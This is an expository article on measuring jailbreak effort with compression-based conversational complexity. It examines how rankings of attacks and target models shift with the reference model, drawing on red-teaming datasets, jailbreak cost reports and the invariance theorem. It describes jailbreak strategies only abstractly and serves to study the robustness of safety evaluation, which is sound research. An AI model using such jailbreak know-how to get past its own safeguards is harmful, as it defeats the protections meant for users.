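# How Much Compression-Based Measures of Jailbreak Effort Depend on the Reference Model

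## How a conversation is turned into a number of bits

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, and many also run separate filters over the conversation. A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get past these restrictions through the wording of the prompt. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines the term by the user's intent to circumvent limits on the model's output. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) defines it by the result, and counts any conversation that produces harmful, toxic or inappropriate content, whatever the user intended. Red-teaming is organised jailbreaking, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

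Attackers usually succeed eventually, so how much work they needed is often more informative than whether they succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many kinds of harmful request, for every system the institute had tested. It also compares two systems released six months apart. An expert broke one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the other took more than seven hours and a newly invented attack, roughly 40 times the effort. The research organisation FAR.AI measures effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost of reliably jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at under 300 dollars each, and reported that FAR.AI did not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

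A compression-based measure of jailbreak effort needs only a record of the conversation, whereas measures that rely on attackers require new attacks on each system. The researcher uses a second language model, the reference model, to calculate how many bits it would take to encode what the user typed. Text that the reference model predicts well takes few bits and counts as little effort. The concern is that another reference model will give different numbers and perhaps rank the attacks differently by difficulty.

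*Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo, 2024) proposes assessing risk by how much effort a harmful conversation takes, on the view that harm is more dangerous when it is easier to reach. Burden and colleagues argue that risk would ideally be calculated as an expected value, based on how many users seek harm, which conversations they have, what the model answers, and how bad each answer is. But nobody can estimate those probabilities with any confidence, because the space of users and conversations is vast and representative data are hard to get.

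### The shortest program that prints a text

The measure is based on Kolmogorov complexity, an idea from the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the text and stops. A thousand characters that repeat "ab" have low complexity because one line of code prints them all, while a thousand characters chosen at random almost certainly have high complexity because no program that prints them is much shorter than the text itself. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the text when given some other text as input. For example, a reply that merely repeats the question has very low complexity when the question is the input.

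No program can compute this quantity for every text. A search can find shorter and shorter programs that print the text, but it may never establish that it has found the shortest. Some shorter candidates may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will run forever or is just slow.

However, it is easy to get an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity. A lossless compressor such as gzip shrinks a file so that it can be recovered exactly. The compressed file and the decompressor together amount to a program that prints the original, so the file's Kolmogorov complexity is at most their combined size plus a few bits for joining them. It may be much smaller. For example, gzip can shrink a text file of the first million digits of pi only by exploiting the fact that every character is a digit, but a few lines of code can generate the whole file.

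### From predictions to bits

*An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) divides every compressor into two stages, modelling and coding. Modelling means finding the regularities in the data, and coding means writing the result in as few bits as possible. A language model can do the modelling by assigning a probability, at each point in a text, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The usual method for the coding stage is arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s that uses these probabilities to turn the text into a string of bits.

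Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gives the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into pieces, one for each possible first token, each as wide as the token's probability. If the actual first token corresponds to the piece from 0 to 1/2, the coder keeps that piece and cuts it up again in proportion to the probabilities for the second token. The actual second token gets a quarter of the width, say from 1/8 to 1/4. The third gets an eighth of that piece, say from 13/64 to 14/64. Any number inside this last interval identifies the whole text, and the six binary digits 001101 specify the interval exactly. The text therefore takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, one for each halving of the interval. A receiver with the same model repeats the cuts, checks at each step which piece contains the number, and reads off the tokens in order.

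The general rule is that a token of probability p costs −log₂ p bits. For a whole text the costs add up, as in the formula that *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text with language models, gives for arithmetic coding:

code length = −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, and the bar means "given what came before". The sum equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole text. Probabilities are seldom powers of two, so the last interval seldom matches a binary fraction, and the coder needs slightly more bits to specify a number inside it. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, put the excess at less than two bits for the entire text, however long, if the arithmetic is exact. Researchers who want only the count skip the coding step and add up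 the logarithms, so their bit counts have decimals.

*Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) points out that every lossless compressor also implies a probability model, since compressing a text to n bits in effect assigns it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. Gzip can therefore serve as a reference model, as a neural network can, though it predicts English much less well. When Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of the English Wikipedia in pieces of 2,048 bytes, gzip reduced it to 48.1% of its size, while Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9%.

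That 8.9% excludes the size of Llama 2, which a receiver would need to decode the text. When Delétang and colleagues included the model, at two bytes per parameter, the compressed Wikipedia came to 1,408.9% of the original. The code length of a text is an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity only after one adds the length of a program that contains the reference model. Llama 2's parameters alone take about 112 billion bits, while the code length of a typical chat message is a few dozen or a few hundred. If one reference model scores every text, this addition is the same for all of them and cancels out when they are compared. But the code length on its own is best understood as a measure of how well one particular model predicted the text, rather than as the length of the shortest program that produces it.

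### The length and the complexity of a conversation

Burden and colleagues treat a conversation as a series of messages in which the user sends u₁, the model replies with m₁, the user sends u₂, and so on. The conversational length is the total length of the user's messages alone, in any unit. In their example, the user asks "What is the capital of France?", the model answers that it is Paris, and the user then asks "What is its population?" The two questions total 53 characters, or 424 bits at eight bits per character. The minimum conversational length for a given output is the length of the shortest user input that makes the model produce it.

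Length alone is a crude measure of effort. Burden and colleagues imagine three conversations that end in the same harmful answer. In the first, the user writes an elaborate fictional scene. In the second, the user types a very short string that looks like a cipher, and in the third, the user makes a plain request in two steps. The cipher is the shortest, but an ordinary person would be unlikely to come up with it.

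Hence the second measure, conversational complexity, or CC. It is the Kolmogorov complexity of the user's messages, each one taken given the conversation so far:

CC = K(u₁) + K(u₂ | h₁) + … + K(uₙ | hₙ₋₁)

where hᵢ stands for everything that both sides have written up to the end of turn i. In the formal definition the user is the reference machine. In the theory that phrase means the computer on which the shortest program has to run, and with a person in its place the formula is supposed to express how hard this person, knowing what he or she knows, would find it to produce each message. A journal version, *Conversational complexity for assessing risk in large language models* (2025), keeps the appeal to Kolmogorov complexity.

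Because nobody can run programs on a person, Burden and colleagues put a language model in the user's place. They replace each term K(uᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) with −log₂ p(uᵢ | hᵢ₋₁), where p is the probability the reference model gives the message given the history, calculated token by token as in the three-token example. (One line of their derivation lacks a minus sign, but they intend the sum given here.) For the questions about France, the reference model scores the first with nothing before it and the second after the exchange about Paris, which makes a question about "its population" much less surprising than it would be on its own. The total is a fraction of the 424 bits.

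An ordinary compressor can also be used in place of the language model. The number of bits for a new message is then the compressed size of the history with the message attached, minus the compressed size of the history alone. Burden and colleagues prefer a language model because it has learned human habits of speech, so they expect its counts to be closer to complexity as people perceive it. The language model stands in for what they call a "standard user". The measure depends heavily on this substitution, which needs to be justified separately.

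The minimum conversational complexity, or MCC, is the lowest CC of any conversation that draws a given output from the model under attack. Burden and colleagues use "output" broadly, to include any answer or series of answers with a given property, such as harmfulness. A low MCC means that somebody can get the harmful answer with a simple, predictable request. The exact MCC can't be calculated, because each CC is uncomputable and the minimum runs over all possible conversations. Burden and colleagues instead take the lowest value in a dataset, and they warn that the choice of dataset can change the result considerably. For a fixed reference model, a limited dataset can only make the estimate too high, because adding conversations can lower the minimum but never raise it. The estimate also depends on a single conversation, regardless of the dataset's size.

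Burden and colleagues assume that shorter and simpler input takes the user less effort. They call this reasonable for the average user but admit that it may fit people who are skilled at complex prompts less well. Creo and colleagues hold that there is no single agreed measure of complexity, and compute a range of metrics. The seven hours that the UK AI Security Institute recorded went into finding and developing an attack, whereas CC scores the wording of the resulting conversation and leaves out the failed attempts before it.

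### Target model, reference model and user

The measurement involves two language models and a user. The user writes the messages, the target model is the one under attack, and the reference model does the scoring. The reference model is meant to stand in for somebody like the user.

The target model and the reference model can be different systems. In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, had a long conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, internally named Sydney, which eventually declared its love for him. Burden and colleagues scored Roose's side of the transcript with Llama 2. Roose was the user, Sydney was the target model, and Llama 2 was the reference model. Llama 2 took no part in the conversation, and nobody was trying to jailbreak it. It was used only to assign probabilities to the sentences Roose had typed to Sydney.

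MCC is the minimum number of bits over the conversations in which the target model produces the output. The reference model determines how many bits each conversation takes. The target's replies add no bits of their own, but they are part of the history, so they affect how many bits the user's next message takes by changing how predictable it is.

Burden and colleagues also scored a red-teaming dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which contains about 40,000 conversations with four types of target model that differed in their safety training. A single reference model is enough to compare the four types. Testing whether the result depends on the reference model requires scoring the same conversations again with a different one.

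### Changed counts and changed order

A second round of scoring will nearly always give different numbers, but many changes in the numbers don't affect the effort ranking, which is the order of attacks, or of target models, from least to most effort. The following counts are invented to show the possibilities.

| Reference model | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Order, easiest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
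| P | 40 bits | 60 bits | 90 bits | A, B, C |
| Q | 70 bits | 90 bits | 120 bits | A, B, C |
| R | 80 bits | 120 bits | 180 bits | A, B, C |
| S | 65 bits | 50 bits | 95 bits | B, A, C |

Model Q assigns every attack 30 more bits than P does, and model R assigns every attack twice as many bits as P, so both rank the attacks in the same order as P. Model S's bit counts are closer to P's on average than Q's or R's are, but S puts B before A, a swap called a rank reversal. The size of the disagreement between two reference models is therefore a poor guide to whether they rank attacks in the same order.

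Two attacks trade places when switching reference models changes the gap between them by more than its original size, in the direction that closes it. For example, attack A takes 20 fewer bits than attack B under P. Switching to S adds 25 bits to A and removes 10 from B, a shift of 35 bits, so A now takes 15 more bits than B. Text-specific disagreement is the part of the difference between reference models that varies from one text to another. A small quirk in one model's predictions can reorder attacks that are a few bits apart, but reordering attacks separated by several hundred bits takes a large one.

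The same arithmetic applies to target models, but each target is represented by its successful conversation with the fewest bits. A new reference model may change which conversation that is for one target without changing the order of the targets. Two targets switch places only if the one with the lower minimum under the old reference model has the higher minimum under the new one.

Some uses of the measure depend on more than the order of the attacks. Burden and colleagues propose a risk score in which each conversation contributes its harm multiplied by 2^(−CC), so each extra bit halves the contribution. If attacks A and B are equally harmful, A contributes about a million times as much as B under model P, because the gap between them is 20 bits. The ratio is the same under model Q, although each contribution is about a billion times smaller. Under model R the gap is 40 bits, so the ratio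 is about a trillion, a million times larger than under P, even though both models put the two attacks in the same order.

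## What the jailbreak studies show about changing the reference model

The published evidence includes one real table like the invented one above. Burden and colleagues counted the bits in the user's side of their three imagined conversations with four reference models: zlib (a general-purpose compressor that works like gzip), GPT-2 and GPT-3 davinci (older language models from OpenAI), and Llama 2. The raw length, at eight bits per byte, is included for comparison.

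| Reference model | C1: long fictional scene | C2: short code-like string | C3: plain two-step request | Order, easiest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw length) | 2,224 bits | 128 bits | 504 bits | C2, C3, C1 |
| zlib | 1,480 bits | 128 bits | 408 bits | C2, C3, C1 |
| GPT-2 | 354 bits | 108 bits | 103 bits | C3, C2, C1 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 313 bits | 115 bits | 100 bits | C3, C2, C1 |
| Llama 2 | 352 bits | 134 bits | 115 bits | C3, C2, C1 |

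All three language models rank the jailbreaks in the same order, with the two-step request as the easiest. Zlib ranks the code-like string as easiest instead, so among these reference models, the order changes only when switching between zlib and a language model.

Zlib saves bits by replacing repeated strings with short pointers to their earlier occurrences and by giving frequent characters shorter codes. It has no built-in statistics about English, and a request of 63 characters contains almost no repeats, so zlib shortens the request by only 19%. It shortens the fictional scene by 33% and the code-like string not at all. These savings are so small that ranking the texts by zlib size gives the same order as ranking them by length. (Gzip did better on Wikipedia, where it could look for repeats in 2,048 bytes at a time.) GPT-2 was trained on English text, so it shortens the request by 80%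 but the string by only 16%.

The code-like string takes 134 bits under Llama 2, six more than its raw length. This can happen because a language model can give a token a very low probability. Llama 2 gave the string a lower probability than a model that treats every byte as equally likely would. As an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity, 134 bits is needlessly loose. An encoder could add one bit at the start of each message to signal whether the rest is raw or compressed, and the string would then take 129 bits and the request 116. The string would still have the higher count, but the gap would shrink from 19 bits to 13. Burden and colleagues, though, want a high number for text that an ordinary user would be unlikely to type, so a count above the raw length is acceptable for their purpose.

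### How much the gaps move

The string takes 5 bits more than the request under GPT-2, 15 more under GPT-3 and 19 more under Llama 2. Switching from GPT-2 to Llama 2 adds 26 bits to the string and 12 to the request, and subtracts 2 from the fictional scene. The gap between string and request therefore grows by 14 bits, which is almost three times the 5-bit gap under GPT-2. Their order stays the same because the gap happened to widen, and a shift of the same size in the other direction would have reversed it.

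The fictional scene's rank is secure because it takes at least 198 bits more than either of the others under every language model, and the largest change in any of these gaps is 48 bits.

The agreement among the three language models is only weak evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the reference model. The fictional scene is more than four times as long as the request, so almost any reference model would rank it last, and only the order of the other two examples was in doubt. If each model had ordered that pair at random, all three would have agreed one time in four. The models were also trained on similar data, largely English text from the internet, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent models would be. Finally, Burden and colleagues made up the examples to illustrate the difference between length and complexity, and real attacks are unlikely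 to differ so clearly.

### The red-team conversations

There is much more data for real conversations, but effectively only one reference model. Burden and colleagues used Llama 2 to calculate CC for conversations in Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, each of which has a harmlessness score. They labeled the fifth with the lowest scores harmful and the fifth with the highest scores harmless, then compared the two groups. The harmful conversations had a slightly higher median CC and a longer tail of high values, but the groups overlapped a great deal.

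The dataset includes four types of target model. The first is a plain language model with no safety training. The second had context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though its prompt contained instructions to be harmless. The third had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings reward safe answers. The fourth used rejection sampling, which generates several answers and discards those that seem harmful. Harmful conversations tended to have higher CC for all four types, though Burden and colleagues caution that the rejection-sampling group contains too few harmful conversations for a firm conclusion.

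They also tested whether CC and conversational length together could predict which conversations were harmful. They used XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, and measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table below gives the AUROC for each target model, the number of conversations, and the MCC, which is the lowest CC among harmful conversations.

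| Target model | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | AUROC | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 1,401 | 361 | 0.818 | 43.7 bits |
| Context distillation | 6,211 | 1,385 | 0.737 | 52.5 bits |
| RLHF | 158 | 3,580 | 0.622 | 56.8 bits |
| Rejection sampling | 22 | 2,467 | 0.455 | 73.5 bits |

The prediction works fairly well for the plain model and fails for rejection sampling. Burden and colleagues split each dataset into 20 parts and tested on one part at a time. This left about one harmful rejection-sampling conversation per part, so the 0.455 for rejection sampling is mostly noise. They also report a Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, where lower is better. They compared the predictor with a baseline that used only the overall share of harmful conversations. The predictor did better for the plain model (0.108 against 0.163)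 and context distillation (0.115 against 0.149), but slightly worse for RLHF (0.044 against 0.041) and rejection sampling (0.010 against 0.009).

These results provide little evidence about how the choice of reference model matters, because the predictor had both the length and the CC of each conversation. Length and CC have a correlation of 0.949 in this dataset, so length alone, which can be measured without a reference model, might predict harm almost as well. Harmful conversations would probably also have higher CC on average under another reference model, because they are longer.

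Length may also explain much of what Burden and colleagues found in Kevin Roose's conversation with Sydney. They plotted Llama 2's count for each of Roose's messages and saw spikes when Roose brought up a "shadow self" and asked Sydney to imagine what it might do. They attributed the spikes to more abstract and context-dependent questions. But their two examples of low-complexity questions have four and six words, while their example of a high-complexity question has more than twenty. The counts are totals for each message, so even zlib would probably show a spike at the longer question.

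### The claim of robustness

Burden and colleagues list Llama 2's biased training data and short context window among their study's limitations. But they also report, in one sentence, that "limited pilot tests" with GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 gave similar results, and they infer some degree of robustness across language models.

Burden and colleagues give no numbers for these tests and don't specify how many conversations they rescored or which results were similar. If they found again that harmful conversations have a higher average CC, that is believable but unsurprising, because CC closely follows length. If the four target models kept their order by MCC, that would be much stronger evidence, since each MCC depends on a single short conversation. Their statement that results were similar could mean either. The abstract of the journal version, published in *EPJ Data Science* in November 2025, again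 describes scoring with "a reference LLM" and mentions no comparison between several.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study that scores the same jailbreak conversations with several reference models and compares the resulting rankings. Such a study would not be difficult, because Burden and colleagues state that their results for individual conversations are public, and the red-teaming dataset is also public.

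Other researchers have avoided the problem by scoring every attack with the same simple model. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) used a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. They built it from counts in about a trillion tokens of text. One of their reasons was that perplexity, a measure based on the average code length per token, is "incomparable across different LLMs" when language models calculate it. A fixed scorer puts every attack on the same scale, but it can't show whether another scorer would have ranked them in the same order.

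*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses no reference model at all. It takes the number of tokens a jailbreak adds to the prompt as a proxy for the jailbreak's complexity, and compares this with how much worse the target model then performs on benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.69 overall, but it was 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.41 on a biology benchmark whose prompts were already very long. A plain token count can therefore predict how much a jailbreak reduces the model's performance. As a measure of the user's effort, however, it has the weakness that Burden and colleagues wanted to fix. On their three examples, it would probably rank the code-like string first, as zlib does.

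### What a few bits do to the estimate of risk

The MCC figures are where the choice of reference model could do the most damage. In the risk score that Burden and colleagues propose, a conversation's weight, 2^(−CC), halves with every extra bit. They argue that the simplest harmful conversation therefore dominates the sum, and so they approximate the risk as

risk ≈ 2^(−MCC) × harm of the simplest harmful conversation

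The published estimates leave out the harm and give only the weights. By this calculation, the plain model is about 440 times as risky as the context-distilled model, which is about 20 times as risky as the RLHF model. The RLHF model is about 110,000 times as risky as the one with rejection sampling. The factor of 20 comes from the 4.3-bit difference between 52.5 and 56.8 bits.

Switching the reference model from GPT-2 to Llama 2 changed the gap between the code-like string and the two-step request by 14 bits, which is a factor of about 16,000 in risk. If another reference model shifted the gap between context distillation and RLHF by 14 bits in the direction that narrows it, the order would reverse, and the RLHF model would come out about 800 times as risky as the context-distilled one. The 8.8-bit gap between the plain model and context distillation could also reverse. Rejection sampling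 would keep its place because it is 16.7 bits above its nearest neighbour.

The figure of 14 bits may be too pessimistic for these four conversations, because it comes from a comparison that involves a code-like string, and language models may well differ more over odd strings of characters than over ordinary English. The excerpts that Burden and colleagues print for the four minima are short, plain questions and requests with no trick in them. Their three examples include only one conversation of that kind, with counts of 103, 100 and 115 bits, so the table doesn't show how far the gap between two plain requests would move. But a shift of just over 4 bits would be enough to reverse the closest pair.

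A new reference model could more easily change which conversation is the simplest for a given target if other conversations are nearly as simple. Burden and colleagues give some indication of how close the others are by reporting the sum of the weights over all harmful conversations as well as the weight of the simplest one.

| Target model | Weight of the simplest conversation | Sum over all harmful conversations | Share due to the simplest |
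|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 7.01 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 11.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 61% |
| Context distillation | 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.80 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 23% |
| RLHF | 8.17 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8.77 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 93% |
| Rejection sampling | 7.28 × 10⁻²³ | 10.5 × 10⁻²³ | 69% |

For RLHF, the simplest conversation provides 93% of the sum, so the next simplest takes at least 3.8 bits more. The estimate for this model therefore depends almost entirely on one reference model's score for one short question. For context distillation, the simplest conversation provides less than a quarter of the sum, so several others must be nearly as simple. With another reference model, one of them could easily be the simplest. Using the sums instead of the minima raises the ratio between these two target models from about 20 to about 78, even with the same reference model.

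The order of the target models may also reflect sample size, a weakness that rescoring would not reveal. The more harmful conversations a dataset contains, the lower the minimum is likely to be. Context distillation has 6,211 harmful conversations, RLHF has 158 and rejection sampling has 22, and their MCCs rise in that order. The plain model is an exception, with the lowest MCC but only 1,401 harmful conversations. Having few harmful conversations is partly a sign of a safer model, but it also pushes the MCC up by chance alone, as Burden and colleagues acknowledge for rejection sampling. If two reference models both put these three target models in the same order, their agreement might reflect the sample sizes. Repeatedly drawing 22 harmful conversations at random from each target model and comparing the minima would remove this effect.

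The weighting assumes that users type a given input with a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Burden and colleagues admit that real users may not behave this way, since some deliberately write complicated prompts to get around safeguards, and that the formula would then underestimate the risk. They still defend it as an upper bound. For any computable distribution of user inputs, there is a constant c such that no input is more probable than c × 2^(−K), so the true risk is at most c times the formula's value. This argument doesn't carry over from Kolmogorov complexity to code lengths from Llama 2, because Llama 2 can assign an input a far lower probability than its real frequency among users. Upper bounds on the risk from two target models also can't establish which model is riskier.

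### A study with another reference model and another result

Creo and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind the CC measure, used a different reference model and found almost no difference between jailbreaks and ordinary conversations. They collected 2.2 million conversations from six public sources, including two large logs of general chatbot use (LMSYS and WildChat) and two sources from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference. They then sampled 103,981 of these conversations, spread as evenly as possible across the sources and three categories: successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful jailbreaks and normal conversations.

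They scored the user's messages on 12 metrics. One is the mean negative log-likelihood under Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. Negative log-likelihood is the same as code length, apart from the unit. Another metric is the compression ratio under LZW, an older compressor that replaces repeated strings with short codes. The rest include word count, vocabulary variety, readability, and how far each message continues the subject of the previous one.

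Creo and colleagues report the differences as Cliff's delta. If every item in one group is paired with every item in the other, delta is the share of pairs in which the first group's item is higher minus the share in which the second group's is. Identical distributions give 0, and groups that don't overlap give 1 or −1. The mean delta was 0.016 across 36 comparisons (12 metrics for each of three pairs of categories). Positive and negative values can cancel out in a mean, but the individual values were also small. Creo and colleagues regard anything below 0.15 in size as negligible, and only three comparisons between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations exceeded that: number of words (0.20), variety of vocabulary (−0.18) and LZW compression (−0.16). No other comparison did, including those of likelihood under Gemma.

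Adding 1 to Cliff's delta and dividing by 2 gives an AUROC. The largest difference Creo and colleagues found was in the number of words, and it corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60. The differences under Gemma correspond to AUROCs between 0.425 and 0.575. Burden and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.818 for the plain model. The comparison is rough, because their predictor combined two measures and each delta covers only one, but the two studies clearly disagree.

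It would be a mistake to blame this on the switch from Llama 2 to Gemma, because nearly everything else changed as well.

| | Burden and colleagues | Creo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Llama 2 (7B) | Gemma 3 1B, with LZW as a separate metric |
| Score | Total bits over all the user's messages | Mean for each message |
| Conversations | Red-teaming of four target models | Six public collections, mostly not red-teaming |
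| Labels | Lowest and highest fifths by harmlessness score | Toxicity score above or below 0.5 |
| Comparison group | Red-team attempts that did little or no harm | Normal conversations and unsuccessful jailbreaks |
| Result | Harmful conversations have higher scores | Negligible differences |

The change from a total to a mean could by itself account for much of the conflict. The three example conversations that Burden and colleagues scored are a fictional scene of 278 bytes, a code-like string of 16 bytes and a two-step request of 63 bytes. GPT-2's counts come to 1.3, 6.8 and 1.6 bits per byte, respectively. The fictional scene was the hardest of the three by total bits, but it is the easiest by bits per byte. The same happens with GPT-3, Llama 2 and even zlib, which gives 5.3, 8.0 and 6.5. Dividing by length also removes the only rank reversal in the table, so all four reference models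 give the same order. That order makes little sense as a ranking of effort, because it puts a carefully written scene below a plain request.

Creo and colleagues don't give a formula for their mean, but it is probably an average over the tokens of each message, because it correlates with the text's compressibility and not its length. Such an average doesn't reflect the greater length of jailbreaks. In their data, successful jailbreaks appear to be slightly longer than normal conversations, so a total under Gemma might well have shown a difference in the same direction as the one Burden and colleagues found, though a smaller one.

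The results also depend on how each study labelled and selected its data. Creo and colleagues count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic classifier rates both the user's and the assistant's messages as toxic, as an unsuccessful one if only the user's messages are toxic, and as normal otherwise. A politely worded attack that gets a dangerous answer therefore counts as normal, while an exchange of insults counts as a successful jailbreak. This probably removes many elaborate, high-scoring attacks from the jailbreak categories. Burden and colleagues kept only the two extremes of the harmlessness scale, which tends to make any difference look larger than it would in the full dataset.

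The source of the conversations can make more difference than whether they are jailbreaks. Creo and colleagues compared the two DEF CON events, which drew on the same community, and found a delta of −0.45 for length and 0.39 for LZW compression. Both are well above, in magnitude, the largest delta they found between jailbreaks and normal conversations, 0.20, and they used the same scoring method throughout.

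The two studies also disagree about the shape of the distributions. Burden and colleagues fitted power laws to their CC values, with exponents between about 4.3 and 5.4, and took the fit as a sign of scale-free structure. They conceded that their data span too narrow a range to be sure. Creo and colleagues compared a power law with two alternative distributions for every metric in every category and found no power law in any of the 36 cases. A power-law exponent is also less robust than a ranking, because adding 30 bits to every count changes the exponent but not the ranking. Doubling every count changes neither.

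The closest this second study comes to testing the reference model is its comparison of Gemma and LZW scores for the same messages. Creo and colleagues report a moderate correlation between the two. The difference between whole groups is negligible under Gemma and barely larger under LZW, so both lead to much the same conclusion about groups. But because the correlation is only moderate, the language model and the compressor must rank many pairs of individual messages in opposite orders.

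## What the invariance theorem guarantees and why language models fall outside it

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on a choice of reference, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two computers of a suitable kind, the complexities they give to a text differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the text. Burden and colleagues define CC through Kolmogorov complexity, but the theorem doesn't show that the choice of language model matters little. The fixed number is too large to guarantee that two computers rank texts as short as a typical prompt in the same order, and language models aren't computers of the kind that the theorem covers.

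### One machine imitates another

The theorem is about universal machines, which are computers that can imitate any other computer, given a description of it. Programmers call such a description an interpreter. For example, a laptop runs Python programs using an interpreter in its own machine code.

Let U and V be universal machines, and let p be the shortest program that makes V print a text x. The program p may be gibberish to U, but U can run an interpreter for V followed by p, and will then print x too. If the interpreter is a bits long, the two together take a + K_V(x) bits, where K_V(x) is the complexity of x on V. The shortest program for x on U is at most that long. The same argument works in the other direction, with an interpreter for U that runs on V and takes b bits:

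K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b

The same two interpreters work for every text, so a and b don't depend on x. These two constants are the invariance constants, one for each direction.

Bédard (2025) works out the constant for a standard universal machine, U, in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. Bédard numbers all Turing machines, the simple abstract computers of the theory. To imitate a machine whose number has k binary digits, U reads k 1s and a 0, which mark the number's length, then the number itself, and then that machine's program. The input is therefore 2k + 1 bits longer than the program alone.

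Bédard also points out that the theorem does not hold for every universal machine. It requires machines that can run each other's programs with at most a fixed number of extra bits. A machine could, for example, accept programs only as a row of 1s, with the length of the row encoding the program. It could still imitate any computer, but a 100-bit program would become a row of at least 2¹⁰⁰ ones, and no constant would cover the increase for programs of every length.

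### When a ranking carries over

Suppose that attack x takes fewer bits than attack y on machine U, and that the gap between them is g bits. Switching to V can lower the count for y by at most a and raise the count for x by at most b. The gap on V is therefore at least g − (a + b), and the order is certain to survive only if

g > a + b

Suppose each interpreter takes 300 bits, which is less than 38 characters of text. Interpreters for practical languages run to millions of bits. Even with such short interpreters, the gap between two attacks would have to exceed 600 bits for the theorem to guarantee their order, and many prompts take only about 100 bits. In the table of three example conversations, the largest gap under Llama 2 was 237 bits, and the MCCs of the four target models all lie within 30 bits of each other. Even if these counts were true Kolmogorov complexities, the theorem would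 not guarantee the order of any pair. It would guarantee orderings that are already obvious, such as a megabyte of random characters ranking above a one-line question.

The condition is harder to meet for conversations with several turns, because CC sums a separate complexity for each message, and each of these can change by the full constant. If both attacks have two turns, the gap has to exceed 1,200 bits. A definition that used one program for the user's whole side of the conversation would include the interpreter only once.

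Bédard concedes that the constant between two programming languages may be large, but considers it irrelevant for strings that are long enough. This is reasonable for the mathematical theory, which mostly concerns strings that grow without limit, but jailbreak prompts are limited in length.

If the gap is smaller than a + b, the order might change, but it doesn't have to. For any given pair of texts, though, one can always construct a universal machine that reverses their order, as Delahaye and Zenil (2008) note in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*.

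### The search for a natural machine

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example of such a construction. Let s be a string recording the results of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, the shortest program for s almost certainly takes about a million bits. A second machine prints s when its input is a single 0, and when the input starts with 1, it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This second machine is also universal, but on it s has a complexity of one bit. The complexity of every other string rises by only one bit, so s moves from near the bottom of any ranking by simplicity to the top. The two invariance constants are very unequal. The second machine needs only one extra bit to simulate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate the second, because the interpreter has to contain s.

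Most people would consider Müller's second machine rigged. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the problem "more of a philosophical nuisance", since a designer would have to know s in advance to build such a machine. They propose counting a machine as natural if a short interpreter for it exists on some agreed reference machine, a test that Müller's second machine fails. They admit that the test is circular, because the agreed machine should itself be as natural as possible, but they think the exact choice has little practical effect. Any two natural machines would have short interpreters for each other and therefore give similar complexities.

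Counting a machine as natural only if it needs a short interpreter excludes machines with a million-bit string built in, but it doesn't reliably exclude machines with a prompt built in. A machine with a 100-bit prompt built in needs an interpreter only slightly longer than 100 bits. If "short" means a few hundred bits, that machine counts as natural even though it ranks the prompt as easier than anything else. Excluding it would require a limit below about 100 bits, and it is doubtful that any two independently designed machines would meet that limit. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of machine remains an issue for short sequences.

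Müller tried to avoid choosing a machine by averaging over all of them, giving little weight to machines that are hard to imitate. The weights were to come from a random walk among machines. At each step, the current machine receives one random bit. It then treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, and the walk moves to that machine if it is universal. If the walk visited each machine with a stable long-run frequency, those frequencies could serve as weights, and contrived machines would have low ones.

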